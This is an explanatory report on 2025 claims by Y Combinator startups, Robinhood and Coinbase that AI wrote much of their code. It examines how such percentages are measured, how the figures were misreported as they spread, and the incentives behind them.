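# Claims by startups and fintech companies in 2025 that AI wrote most of their code

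## What a percentage of AI-written code counts

In 2025 startups and fintech companies began publishing the percentage of their code that AI had written, and three of these figures spread widely. A quarter of the founders then in the startup accelerator Y Combinator said that AI had generated more than 95% of their codebase, according to Y Combinator's March video *Vibe Coding Is The Future*. In July Vlad Tenev, chief executive of the brokerage Robinhood, said that AI wrote about half of the company's new code in a podcast interview, 20VC's *Robinhood Founder & CEO, Vlad Tenev* (2025). In September Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that AI generated about 40% of the company's new code each day, according to The Block's *Brian Armstrong says about 40% of Coinbase's daily code is AI-generated* (2025).

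The startups' 95% is not directly comparable with the 50% and the 40%, because it refers to all the code a startup has, while the other two refer to code written recently. There is also no common rule for deciding when code counts as written by AI.

Programmers write software as text instructions, called code, in a language such as Python. A company's codebase is all the code behind its products, and it can run to millions of lines. Programmers keep it in a repository, a store that records every change. The website GitHub hosts many public repositories. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit, and often submits commits as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before the changes are added to the codebase.

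Programmers use AI mainly in two forms, both built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Autocomplete suggests the next words or lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion but still types much of the code. A coding agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request for a login page, and carries it out over many steps and files, testing and rewriting its own code, so the programmer may type only the instruction.

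The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in early 2025 for building software by prompting an AI with little attention to the code, to the point where one can "forget that the code even exists". The term describes a way of working and doesn't specify how much of the code AI must write. A high percentage of AI-written code doesn't prove that a team is vibe coding, because the team can have an agent write nearly everything and still read each line before using it.

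### The choices behind a percentage

An AI share of code is the percentage of a body of code credited, by count or estimate, to an AI tool rather than a person. The codebase share covers all the code a company has at a given moment, while the new-code share covers only code written or changed in a given period, such as a day or a year.

A company's new-code share can be much higher than its codebase share. A hypothetical company has 10 million lines of code, all written before it started using AI. In one year it adds 1 million lines, and AI writes 40% of them. The new-code share for that year is 40%, but the codebase share is 400,000 lines out of 11 million, or 3.6%. Even if AI had written every added line, the company would have to add 190 million lines to reach a codebase share of 95% without deleting old code, which would take 190 years at 1 million lines a year.

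Nearly all the code at a startup a few months old is new, so AI's share of the whole codebase is almost the same as its share of new code. The founders can report that AI wrote 95% of their codebase while relying on it no more, day to day, than a team at an old company where AI has still written less than 10% of the codebase.

The percentage also depends on the unit counted. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) divides the characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones typed by hand. By June 2024 the result was 50%. The total excluded pasted text, which raises the share. In October 2024 Google said that AI generated about a quarter of its code, a figure that TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* repeats. The October figure probably used a broader total, since Chandra and Tabachnyk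 had reported continued growth, which makes a collapse in AI use unlikely.

The percentage also depends on whether lines or pull requests are counted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, pull requests with traces of AI made up 16.8% of those submitted across 1,152 repositories but 22.5% of the submitted lines, because they tended to be longer. Some companies give only a count, which can't be converted to a percentage without the total number of pull requests. For example, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the practice, agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 finished pull requests a week with no human-written code in them.

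A company must also decide what text counts as code. Most products depend on libraries, which are ready-made code by outside programmers and can be far larger than the product's own code. Counting libraries would usually lower the AI share, but one Y Combinator partner interpreted the survey's question as excluding them. Tests, which are small programs that check whether the main one works, can raise the share if an agent writes them in bulk. Documentation, the text that explains the code, can have the same effect. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written*, which explains the metric used by the AI code editor Windsurf, acknowledges that the metric counts documentation along with code.

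Some lines are also harder to write than others. Cognition says that programs often contain ten or a hundred times as much routine code as core logic, and that AI tends to write the routine code. A programmer could therefore do all the difficult work and still be credited with only a few percent of the code.

The percentage varies most when people and AI tools both work on the code. In another invented example, a project gains 1,000 lines. A person typed 300, autocomplete supplied 200, and an agent wrote 500, of which the person later edited 100.

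| What counts as AI code | Lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lines that nobody edited | 400 | 40% |
| All agent lines | 500 | 50% |
| Agent lines and autocomplete | 700 | 70% |
| All code written with AI help | 1,000 | 100% |

The 100% figure includes even the 300 lines the person typed, because AI took part in the work that produced them. Every row describes the same project accurately. The gap between Robinhood's 50% and Coinbase's 40% is no larger than the gap between the first two rows, which differ only in who is credited with 100 edited lines.

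In *The Art of Analytics*, Codeium, the company later renamed Windsurf, counted only the AI-generated lines that programmers left unchanged. If a programmer accepted five lines and changed three, the tool got credit for two. By this measure, Codeium reported that 44.6% of newly committed code came from its tool, across more than 700,000 individual users.

### Four ways to get a number

The easiest way to get a percentage is to ask a founder or executive for a self-estimate, which is a judgment made without counting code. Its accuracy depends on memory and impression. Even people who use AI tools every day can mistake the direction of the tools' effect. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, discussed in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, developers felt that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The trial measured time, not authorship, so it doesn't show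 whether founders guess their AI share too high or too low.

Some people with better data than founders have declined to give a percentage. Boris Cherny, who heads the unit behind Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told NPR that the agent wrote "most code" but would not give a figure. "We're still working on the science," he said in a story that Michigan Public (2025) carried in October.

Tool telemetry uses the coding tool's own usage records instead of a guess. Windsurf calculates the AI share as 100 × W / (W + D), where W is the bytes of new code from AI results the programmer accepted, and D is the bytes the programmer typed, including manual changes to AI output. A byte is roughly one character. Windsurf measures the share at each commit, so AI code that the programmer deletes before then does not count. Neither W nor D includes large pastes or file moves.

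Windsurf's change to this formula shows how much the definition affects the percentage. Until 12 June 2025, Windsurf counted only autocomplete in W and left the agent's edits out of both W and D. Applied to the invented 1,000 lines, and ignoring the later edits, the old rule gives 200 lines out of 500, or 40%. The new rule gives 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Windsurf's real figures also rose overnight. Most customers had seen 30–50% before the change, and Cognition told them to expect 85% or more afterwards, often above 95%. Its own staff's figure was 95% in the Windsurf editor, which includes an agent, and 41% in add-ons without one.

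Cursor's *Usage Analytics* explains that Cursor, a rival editor, stores a signature, a kind of fingerprint, of each line its AI suggests and compares these signatures with the lines that the same programmer later commits. Lines that match count as AI code, and the rest count as "Other". Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* shows that the non-AI figure is the total minus the matched lines. Code pasted from a different chatbot therefore counts as non-AI, as does an AI line whose signature no longer matches because a program has automatically tidied its layout. Both errors make the AI share too low. Windsurf's method can make the share too high, because it leaves large pastes out of the total even when they contain human-written code.

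Telemetry is thus an actual count, but it covers only the code that one vendor's tool can detect, and the vendor may change the counting rules. When a Cursor customer asked why the figures had moved, a reply in the forum thread *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed* explained that the calculation had become more refined and that values for past periods could now look different. Vendors also count code at different stages. Sourcegraph's *Percentage of code written (PCW) by Cody* describes a metric for the coding assistant Cody that counts code inserted into the editor, whether or not anyone keeps it. Vendors have an interest in high numbers, though Cognition recommends using its metric to track change over time and warns against treating the level as an exact measure of value.

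Outsiders cannot see a company's telemetry, but they can look for traces of coding agents in public code. Many agents sign the commits they help write, submit pull requests from their own accounts or leave settings files in the repository. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) uses such traces, counted in the companion study *Agentic Much?* (2026), to estimate that 15–19% of GitHub projects showed signs of coding agents by mid-October 2025. The figure is a share of projects, so a project with a handful of agent commits counts as much as one where agents helped with most commits.

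Counting labels misses much AI-written code, because autocomplete usually leaves no label and programmers can switch off the signatures of some agents. In a survey of more than 180 million repositories, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that searching only for agents' own accounts undercounts Claude Code by a factor of thirty. Labels can also overstate AI's share, since a signature covers a whole commit even when a person wrote half of it.

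The remaining method uses a classifier, a program that guesses from the code itself whether a person or an AI wrote it, so it needs neither the company's records nor a signature. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues applied one to more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions (self-contained blocks of code that each do one job) in the United States. The journal *Science* published the study later, but the estimate dates to the end of 2024, according to *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* from Complexity Science Hub, the institute that led the work. It therefore predates all three company figures.

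An earlier version of the paper, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), gives the method in detail. The researchers collected 4,000 functions by human programmers, some from 2018, before AI coding tools were in use. One language model described what each function did, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The researchers then trained a model called GraphCodeBERT to tell the AI functions from the human ones. In a test on functions held back from training, it gave a randomly chosen AI function a higher score than a randomly chosen human one about 96% of the time.

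The researchers then corrected for the classifier's remaining mistakes. Let d be the share of all functions that the classifier flags as AI-written, t the share of AI-written functions it correctly flags, and f the share of human-written functions it wrongly flags. The estimated share of AI-written functions is (d − f) / (t − f). With invented values of 35% for d, 90% for t and 10% for f, the estimate is 25/80, or about 31%.

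The correction is accurate only if t and f are the same as they were in the test. Suppose a newer AI model writes code that the classifier catches only 60% of the time. In a sample where AI wrote half the functions, the classifier would correctly flag 30% of all functions and wrongly flag another 5%. The total would again be 35%, so the formula would still return 31%, although the true share was 50%.

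Later tests suggest that this is a problem in practice. *AICD Bench* (2026) found that detectors do poorly on code unlike their training data, including code from unfamiliar models and in other programming languages. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, ran detectors on the output of seven code generators. GPT-Sniffer, which has a similar design to Daniotti and colleagues' classifier, labelled almost every sample as AI-written, including human code. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), detectors marked 82% of one project's code from 2021 as probably AI-written, and 70% of its code from 2025. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so most of the earlier flags must be false alarms. These are raw rates, whereas the 29% has false alarms subtracted, which makes it a better estimate for 2024 but still a poor guide to code from 2025 or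 2026.

Newer evidence comes from visible traces of AI use, and it shows a steep rise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that the share of submitted pull requests with such traces rose from 3.0% in the last quarter of 2025 to 16.8% in the second quarter of 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents in new projects at more than twice the rate in the same researchers' earlier sample, with strong signs that the search had missed some. The 16.8% is not evidence of a decline from the 29% for 2024, because it covers only pull requests with a visible trace, while the 29% is an estimate of the share of Python functions written by AI, with or without a trace. Neither GitHub traces nor a classifier run on public commits can be used to check the figures for Robinhood or Coinbase, because their product code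 is mostly private.

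## March 2025: Y Combinator's survey of its Winter batch

The 95% figure comes from a survey in which Y Combinator asked founders in its Winter 2025 batch to estimate how much of their code AI had written. Y Combinator funds startups in groups called batches and trains each batch for about three months, after which the startups pitch to other investors at Demo Day. On 5 March 2025, Y Combinator released a half-hour video in which four of its partners discussed the survey answers.

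About ten minutes in, the partner Jared Friedman said the question was "What percent of your code base do you estimate is AI generated?" A quarter of the founders had answered more than 95%. Friedman took the question to mean the share of characters produced by a language model rather than typed by a person, excluding imported libraries. This was his own interpretation, and nothing he said suggests that the founders were given the same definition, so some may have counted all code written with AI help.

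The partners also asked founders which tools they used. Cursor was by far the most popular editor, and Windsurf was gaining on it. A Windsurf user who checked the editor's own percentage of AI-written code that month would probably have seen much less than 95%, because the formula did not yet include the agent's edits. When an agent had written most of the code, the founder's guess could easily have been more accurate.

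### How the wording changed

Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive and another of the four partners in the video, repeated the result in a post on X. Fore (2025), in *Silicon Valley CEO says ‘vibe coding’ lets 10 engineers do the work*, reported Tan as saying in the post that 25% of the current startups had used language models to write 95% of their lines of code. This version replaced founders with startups, although a startup often has two or more founders and they may not all have replied. It also replaced characters with lines and, most importantly, dropped the word "estimate", so readers will assume that somebody counted the lines.

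The headline of TBPN Digest's *Garry Tan* (2025), a summary of an interview with Tan dated 6 March, put the AI share at 95% of the whole batch's code, though the text below it gave that figure for only a quarter of the batch. The survey result doesn't support the headline. If a quarter of founders were above 95% and the rest anywhere from 0% to 95%, the average founder's answer could have been anywhere from 24% to 96%.

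The exclusion of libraries also changed in Techmeme's *YC Managing Partner Jared Friedman says that for 25% of the W25* (2025), which described it as an exclusion of code "for importing libraries". That would most naturally mean the short lines that load a library, but Friedman had excluded the libraries themselves.

Tan also drew conclusions from the figure. According to LeadDev's *95% AI-written code?* (2025), Tan told CNBC that founders no longer need "a team of 50 or 100 engineers" and don't have to raise as much money. Tan suggested that an engineer who couldn't get a job at Meta or Google might now build a business making $10 million or $100 million a year with ten people. Tan also said the batch as a whole was growing 10% a week.

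### How far the answers can be trusted

Friedman stressed that the founders who reported more than 95% were highly technical, could have built their products by hand, and would have done so a year earlier. The partners acknowledged a few exceptions, such as the founders of the startup Dispatch, who had no classical training in computer science. An attendee complained in the newsletter *YC Demo Day Winter 2025* (2025) that the headlines had left out the founders' technical skill.

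The codebases were also young. The batch ran from January to March 2025. In the call for applications, *YC Winter 2025 batch applications due by Tuesday, November 12, 2024*, Friedman and Epstein (2024) reassured founders that many famous Y Combinator companies had applied with little more than an idea. Someone who has spent a few months on a small program, and wrote or prompted most of it, is in a good position to say where the code came from, unlike an executive guessing about the work of thousands of engineers.

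An extreme share is also easier to estimate roughly than a middling one. In a project of 20,000 lines, a share above 95% means that people typed fewer than 1,000 lines, and a founder would surely notice the difference between that and typing half the program. Telling 95% from 85% is harder because both feel like letting the AI do nearly everything, even though 85% means three times as much typing. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that many founders had stopped writing most of their code by hand, but weaker evidence that the AI's share was above 95%.

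In the same survey, some founders also estimated how much faster AI let them code, and their answers suggest that founders did not always weigh their numbers carefully. One said that AI let him code three times as fast. The founder of a startup called Trainloop put the speed-up at a hundredfold, up from tenfold a month or more earlier. Taken literally, that would fit a year of 250 working days into two and a half days.

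Y Combinator did not publish the questionnaire, the number of replies or the answers below 95%, and nobody reported checking an estimate against a repository. Without the number of replies, the reported quarter can't be converted into a number of companies. Hamamoto (2026), in *I read all 236 companies in YC Summer 2026*, used Y Combinator's public directory to put the Winter 2025 batch at 166 companies, and the Demo Day newsletter gave the number of presentations as 160. The quarter would be about 40 companies only if every company replied exactly once. With 60 replies, it would be 15 founders. Founders who were enthusiastic about AI may also have been more likely to answer a survey about it.

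Y Combinator did not publish the full distribution, so it is unclear how typical the top quarter was. The other startups might have clustered around 90% AI-written code, which would mean nearly the whole batch had changed how it worked, or around 30%, which would make the top quarter unusual. A published median would have shown which was the case.

### Money, debugging and team size

Y Combinator had a financial interest in the story. It invests $500,000 in each startup it accepts, $125,000 of it for 7% of the company and the rest for a further stake whose size depends on the next fundraising. The video came out in the last month of the batch, shortly before many of the startups would look for new investors. Y Combinator also gains from enthusiasm about AI more broadly. In May 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the technology writer John Gruber, who had heard from someone who knows several OpenAI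 investors that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, a stake worth over $5 billion.

The founders also had a motive to exaggerate, since they were answering an investor who plainly admired heavy use of AI. The partners read several answers aloud and named the founder's company, so at least those replies were not anonymous. This doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, but it makes the missing questionnaire and reply count a bigger problem than they would be in a survey by a disinterested researcher.

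To their credit, the partners volunteered findings that made the tools look worse. Founders had found AI "terrible at debugging" (finding and fixing the causes of errors), so people still had to do it. Friedman said a programmer could either give the AI very explicit instructions, as if to a beginner, or throw the faulty code away and ask for a new version. The AI could rewrite a thousand lines in about six seconds, so starting again was often quicker than repairing the code. The partners expected this weakness to shrink, perhaps within six months, because newer reasoning models already debugged much better than the one most founders used.

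Regenerating code in this way keeps the AI share high even when the AI's first attempts fail. The share counts only code that stays in the codebase, so four discarded attempts and one usable one count the same as a single success. It also excludes the hours a founder spends working out which attempt to keep.

Tan also doubted whether such code would hold up under heavy use. Tan said a startup with 95% AI-written code would be tested "a year out, two years out", when it might have a hundred million users and its code would either cope or fail. The partners cited Twitter, which grew quickly on tools that then struggled with the traffic. Their colleague Diana Hu pointed to Facebook, whose original programming language became a bottleneck. Facebook had to hire specialists to build a custom compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. Based on the survey, Hu thought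 the AI tools of early 2025 seemed poor at that kind of engineering.

The engineers whom LeadDev interviewed mostly accepted the percentage but disputed Tan's conclusions. Martin Reynolds of Harness, a company that sells software-delivery tools, advised taking the claim "with a pinch of salt" because it leaves out the work of reviewing and debugging AI code. Hugo Farinha of the testing company Virtuoso QA argued that engineers are valuable for their work on design decisions, performance and security. Tim Ord, a web developer, thought startups might see an early benefit only because they had not yet had to fit the technology to a business. Randall Degges of the security company Snyk was more positive, saying AI made it far less risky for an experienced engineer to start a business.

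Reynolds, Farinha and Degges also have commercial interests, since companies worried about AI-written code are likely to buy delivery, testing and security tools. But a simple calculation supports their point about review. Suppose engineers spend 30% of their time typing code. If AI did all the typing and created no extra work, a job for 100 engineers would still need 70. To reach Tan's figure of ten, AI would also have to take over most of the designing, debugging and reviewing. It may do some of that work, but its 95% share of the characters is not evidence that it does.

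The small size of the teams isn't good evidence either. Startups typically don't hire during the programme because they haven't yet raised money, according to *YC’s Record Breaking W26 Demo Day Recap*, an investor's newsletter about a later batch. The Winter 2025 batch also wasn't typical of software companies. LeadDev noted that around 80% of the batch was building AI products, so its founders were probably quicker than most to use AI for their own code.

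### Whether the startups grew faster

If AI-written code makes startups much more productive, the effect might show up in their growth. Xodarap (2025) tested this in *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly*, a post on the EA Forum and the discussion site LessWrong. Xodarap listed Y Combinator companies and had a language model with web search find what each was worth one and two years after the programme, then adjusted the values for inflation, spot-checked a random sample and verified the top companies by hand. Because ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Xodarap used companies from 2023 onwards as a proxy for those that used generative AI.

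| | One year after the programme | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of companies with data that were from 2023 or later | 34% | 16% |
| Their places among the 20 most valuable | 1 | 1 |
| Average value, 2023 or later | $7.9 million | $13.3 million |
| Average value, earlier batches | $13.3 million | $46.1 million |

The newer companies did worse on every measure. If all companies had the same chance of reaching the top 20, the newer ones would hold, on average, about seven places in the one-year list and three in the two-year list. They would hold one place or none about 0.3% of the time in the one-year list and 15% of the time in the two-year list. Chance therefore can't easily explain the one-year result, but it could well explain the two-year result.

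Besides luck, higher interest rates may have pushed down the value of newer startups, and Y Combinator may have been attracting weaker ones. Private companies often don't disclose what they are worth, and the language model sometimes confused companies with similar names. Xodarap also cited data from the payments company Stripe in which AI companies' revenue grew faster than other companies' revenue. Both findings can be true if investors pay less for each dollar of AI companies' revenue because those companies have high running costs. Xodarap concluded only that generative AI was not powerful enough to show up in the most obvious analysis.

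Readers pointed out that the post did not test Tan's claim. Xodarap had written that Tan called recent batches the fastest-growing ever because of generative AI. One reader objected that Tan's CNBC remark was only about the Winter 2025 batch, but accepted the wider claim for three batches after Xodarap cited an earlier interview in which Tan had said much the same about the summer and fall batches of 2024. Another commenter noted that Tan was talking about weekly growth during a three-month programme, not a company's value two years later. Growth of 10% a week roughly triples a startup in 12 weeks but would multiply it by about 20,000 over two years, so no company keeps it up for long.

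Xodarap published the post on 1 September 2025, less than six months after the Winter 2025 batch finished, so no company in that batch could have had even a one-year value. The post is some evidence against a large early effect of generative AI on startups, but almost no evidence about the founders who said that AI had written 95% of their code.

Tan had not told CNBC what was growing by 10% a week. In Mixergy's *Garry Tan*, an October 2025 interview, the measure was revenue, which had typically grown by 2–4% a week during the programme and now grew by 10–20%. Tan attributed the faster growth mainly to customers, who once saw new software as nice to have but now urgently wanted AI products, rather than to how startups write code. If so, AI could have raised both the startups' revenue and their share of AI-written code without either causing the other.

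### What a 90% share involved for one engineer

Armin Ronacher, who created Flask, a widely used tool for building websites in Python, gave a fuller account of working this way in September 2025. He estimated that AI had written more than 90% of one infrastructure component at his new company. This is one person's estimate and does not cover the rest of the company's software. The programmer Simon Willison thought it worth attention because such claims had until then come mostly from people who sell AI tools (Willison, 2025, *Armin Ronacher*).

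Ronacher had changed his habits only months earlier. In *A Year Of Vibes* (Ronacher, 2025), he recalled that by June he had moved from the Cursor editor to the agent Claude Code and was working "almost entirely hands-off". In a passage that jsr6720 quotes, he explained that the AI's share of his code was below 100% because he was still responsible for the result and kept some tasks away from the AI, knowing he would not be able to approve what it produced.

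Ronacher's example of the risk was a rate limiter, a component that stops users from sending too many requests at once. The agent built one that appeared to work but stored its data badly and lacked jitter, the small random delays that keep many programs from retrying at the same moment. Ronacher knew how rate limiters should behave, so he could fix the faults easily, but he warned that they would be dangerous for someone who didn't. He also found that agents lose track of the whole system, rebuild things that already exist and add structures far too elaborate for the problem, according to the excerpt in jsr6720's *real take on the 90% AI coding hype*.

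The largest gain he described was in research. Questions that would have taken a day or two to settle now took 10 to 15 minutes, because he could have the agent build one or two versions of an idea and try them out. Code from a rejected version never reaches the codebase, so his 90% figure would not reflect the time saved.

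## July to October 2025: Robinhood's estimate and Coinbase's metric

Robinhood's 50% figure was also one person's estimate, but it covered the whole company rather than one component. Vlad Tenev gave it in an interview that 20VC released on 14 July 2025. The episode page describes it as half of all "net new code", a phrase that normally means additions, so it is unclear whether the figure counts old functions that an agent rewrote.

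Tenev acknowledged that his estimate was rough. He said the share could have been more than half, but "it's difficult to tell with these agentic systems", according to McMurray, in *AI now produces half the code of $88bn fintech Robinhood*. Close to 100% of Robinhood's engineers used AI tools. They had moved from GitHub Copilot, which Tenev thought of as autocomplete, to the editors Cursor and Windsurf. An agent in one of these editors writes whole blocks of code, which the engineer edits or sends back for another try, so a finished line may have no single author. Tenev said of the human-written code, "If I had to guess, it's in the minority", as quoted by Shibu (2025), in *Robinhood Is Writing More Code with AI than Google or Microsoft*.

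Tenev's 50% probably didn't come from Windsurf's count, since most customers could expect that count to be 85% or more after the formula changed in June. But engineers using other tools could have lowered the average.

Several reports turned this guess about human code into a firmer claim about AI code. Slashdot's *Robinhood CEO Says Majority of Company's New Code Written by AI* (2025) has "majority" in its headline but gives the estimate as around 50% in its summary. Shibu reported "around 50%" at first and "over 50%" further down. McMurray's headline dropped "new", but the first paragraph kept it.

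A minority share for human code implies a majority share for AI code only if every line is counted as one or the other. Suppose that of 1,000 new lines, a person typed 300, an agent wrote 400 that nobody edited, and both worked on the remaining 300. Human code and AI code are then both in the minority, at 30% and 40%.

Another problem with Shibu's headline is that a higher percentage doesn't mean Robinhood was writing more code with AI than Google or Microsoft, which are far larger companies. Even the percentages may not be comparable, because Tenev's was a guess and the chief executives of Google and Microsoft, who gave figures of about 30%, may have been counting something else.

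### Coinbase's rising figure

Brian Armstrong's figures came from a metric that Coinbase tracked every month. In an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint released on 20 August 2025, he told the host, Stripe cofounder John Collison, that AI was writing about 33% of Coinbase's code. The goal was 50% by the end of the quarter, 30 September. On 3 September he posted on X that the share was about 40% of daily code and that he wanted it above 50% by October.

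Armstrong attached a chart to the post. *Coinbase Says 40% of Daily Code Is AI-Generated*, an item in Particle.news' news digest, puts the chart's starting point at about 18% in April. That figure is approximate because it is a secondhand reading of the chart, and the text of Armstrong's post, as quoted by The Block, doesn't mention April.

If the April figure is right, the share rose by 22 percentage points in about five months, or four to five points a month. The seven-point rise between the podcast and the post looks much faster, but the podcast figure was probably older than its release date, because Collison spoke of the GENIUS Act, a US law on dollar-pegged digital currencies, as having just passed, and President Trump signed it on 18 July. Armstrong's target required another ten points in four weeks, which was ambitious by comparison. Coinbase's engineers had forecast in a blog post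 that AI would overtake human-written code by the end of the year, three months after his deadline.

Many reports omitted the word "daily" from the claim that AI generates 40% of Coinbase's daily code. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO reveals 40% of the company's code is AI generated* left it out of the headline but included it in the first sentence. Bankless' *Brian Armstrong Says 40% of Coinbase's Daily Code Is AI-Generated* had it in the headline, but the summary gave the figure as 40% "of the company's code". The August figure was also reported as a share of all the company's code. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*, put it at about a third of the company's code, and Shibu (2025), in *Coinbase's CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn't Adopt AI Tools*, described the same 33% as both "new code" and "Coinbase's code". Armstrong had said only "code" on the podcast,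 which made the mistake easy.

AI almost certainly had not written 40% of Coinbase's whole codebase. The company had been building it since 2012, and as late as April 2025, AI was writing only about 18% of the new code.

### What Coinbase counted

The blog post with the end-of-year forecast, *Tools for Developer Productivity at Coinbase*, appeared around the beginning of August. In it, Cesmat and Venkatramani explained that the company had first measured AI's share of the code "for lack of a better metric" and was starting to focus on token usage instead. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, so the new measure tracks how heavily engineers use the tools rather than what ends up in the product.

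The post describes the metric as AI-generated lines "relative to human-generated code". Taken literally, this is the ratio of AI lines to human lines, so 40% would mean 40 AI lines for every 100 human lines, or about 29% of the total. The post gives no formula, but Armstrong's wording suggests that the metric is AI's share of the total, which is the more likely reading.

Kyle Cesmat leads a team that builds tools for Coinbase's engineers. In an October interview on the programming podcast Syntax, *Is Coinbase Really Writing Half Their Code With AI?* (2025), he said that the metric counts lines added or deleted. Critics had objected that a company shouldn't just pile up code, because a larger codebase is harder to maintain. Counting deletions gives AI credit for removing code too, but an agent that replaces 100 old lines with 100 new ones is credited with 200 lines, even though the program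 is no longer than before.

Much of the early AI code at Coinbase was tests. The company let teams use AI tools only if they met certain standards, including one for test coverage, the proportion of a program that its tests run. Teams that fell short on coverage used Cursor to write the missing tests, so a rule meant to make AI use safer also raised the share of code written by AI. Cesmat pointed out that high coverage doesn't make tests accurate.

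Cesmat guessed that about 60% of the AI-generated code was in TypeScript, the language that Coinbase uses for its website and other things that users see. Most of the systems behind the website are written in Go. Cesmat didn't say what share of all changed lines were in TypeScript, so we can't calculate how much of the TypeScript AI wrote. Suppose AI wrote 40 of every 100 changed lines, 24 of them in TypeScript. If 40 of the 100 lines were in TypeScript, AI would have written 60% of the TypeScript and about 27% of the other code. If 60 of the lines were in TypeScript, AI would have written 40% of each.

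Neither the post nor the interview explains how Coinbase decides that a line was written by AI. Cesmat said that AI work should always be "attributed", but he meant that the developer is responsible for whatever the tool produces. Coinbase's engineers used Cursor, Copilot, Claude Code and several other tools, some for autocomplete and some for whole tasks. If the company relied on Cursor's records, it would have missed everything from Claude Code, which Cesmat considered the best value of all, and the true share would be higher than 40%. The true share would be lower if Coinbase relied on labels that engineers attach to their pull requests and these counted some lines that people typed as AI's. It is also unclear how Coinbase counts AI lines that a person later edits, and how many lines the percentage is based on.

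Coinbase's figure is still better evidence than Robinhood's. Coinbase's counting rules are unknown, but if they stayed the same, the rise from 18% to 40% is too large to be noise and shows a real trend. Tenev's 50% is a single guess, so it can't show change over time. The 40% and 50% figures are about equally hard to interpret on their own, and comparing them doesn't establish which company relied more on AI.

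### The mandate and the target

On Cheeky Pint, Armstrong recalled hearing that it would take a quarter or two to get half of Coinbase's engineers using AI coding tools. He then posted a message to the whole company telling every engineer to set up the tools by the end of the week, and called a Saturday meeting for anyone who hadn't. Some of those at the meeting had a good reason, such as a trip, but others didn't, "and they got fired". Shibu noted that it was unclear how many of the company's 4,200 people were dismissed. Coinbase did not immediately respond when Quiroz-Gutierrez asked for comment.

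The Block dated the mandate to August 2025, but that was when Armstrong described it. According to Cesmat and Venkatramani, every Coinbase engineer had used Cursor by February, so the mandate probably went out around then or earlier. If so, it didn't produce a high share by itself, because AI was still writing only about 18% of new code two months after every engineer had used Cursor.

Armstrong dismissed people for not setting up the AI tools, rather than for writing too little code with them, and he had told engineers that they didn't need to use AI every day yet. But an engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over this, and then sees Armstrong announce a target for the AI share, has an obvious reason to push that number up. Engineering leaders also received the AI usage figures every month. A Slashdot commenter had written about Robinhood in July, "When the boss starts tracking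 your AI use, your behavior will change."

The AI share of code can rise without any extra useful work. If a team changes 1,000 lines a day, 400 of them written by AI, the share is 40%. Having an agent add 200 lines of redundant tests raises it to 50% (600 of 1,200 lines), but the product stays the same. An engineer can also raise the share by asking an agent for a small fix that would have been quicker to type, which slows the work down. There is no evidence that anyone at Coinbase did either, but readers couldn't tell from the published percentage if they had.

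Coinbase's best protection against padding was its monthly report to engineering leaders, which covered the AI share alongside bugs, incidents, how often teams released new versions and how long a change took to reach users. If the AI share rose while releases became no faster or more frequent, managers would have reason to suspect padding. Outsiders can't run the same check, because the blog post doesn't give values for any of the other measures.

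Token usage is at least as easy to inflate as the share, since an engineer can run an agent all day on pointless tasks. Cesmat also expected it to jump whenever a new tool used twice as many tokens. It may be a good measure of adoption, which is what the post recommends it for, but it is a poor measure of what people achieve with the tools.

In the October interview, Cesmat described a gentler policy than Armstrong's story suggests. He said Coinbase encouraged all its developers to use the tools, but he wouldn't call it "strong, mandatory enablement". He thought it would be wrong to make every engineer use AI all the time. The two accounts are compatible if the order covered only setting up the tools, though a public target for the whole company puts some pressure on everyone to use them.

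### The security critics

Coinbase held more than $420 billion of its customers' digital assets, according to CryptoSlate, so Armstrong's post soon drew objections about security. Larry Lyu, founder of the crypto exchange Dango, called the approach "a giant red flag for any security-sensitive business". Adam Cochran, a partner at the investment firm Cinneamhain Ventures, said he did not want to hear about 40% AI-written code from a company that stores financial assets. He thought AI could help programmers but was unproven at scale in financial infrastructure.

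CryptoSlate introduced them as security specialists, although one runs an exchange and the other invests in startups. Neither pointed to a flaw in Coinbase's code. Cochran also paraphrased the claim as "40% of our code", which suggests much more AI-written code than Armstrong had described. Their objection about risk in general is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that Coinbase had become less secure.

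Richard Wu, cofounder of the crypto company Tensor, defended AI-written code. He argued that AI could write 90% of high-quality code within five years if teams reviewed and tested it properly, and he compared bad AI code to the mistakes of junior engineers. He offered no evidence about Coinbase either.

The most relevant evidence came from Coinbase itself. Cesmat and Venkatramani wrote that growing AI use had increased bugs at the company. They gave no numbers, so it isn't clear whether AI code had more bugs per line or there was simply more code. They also didn't say how serious the bugs were or how many reached customers.

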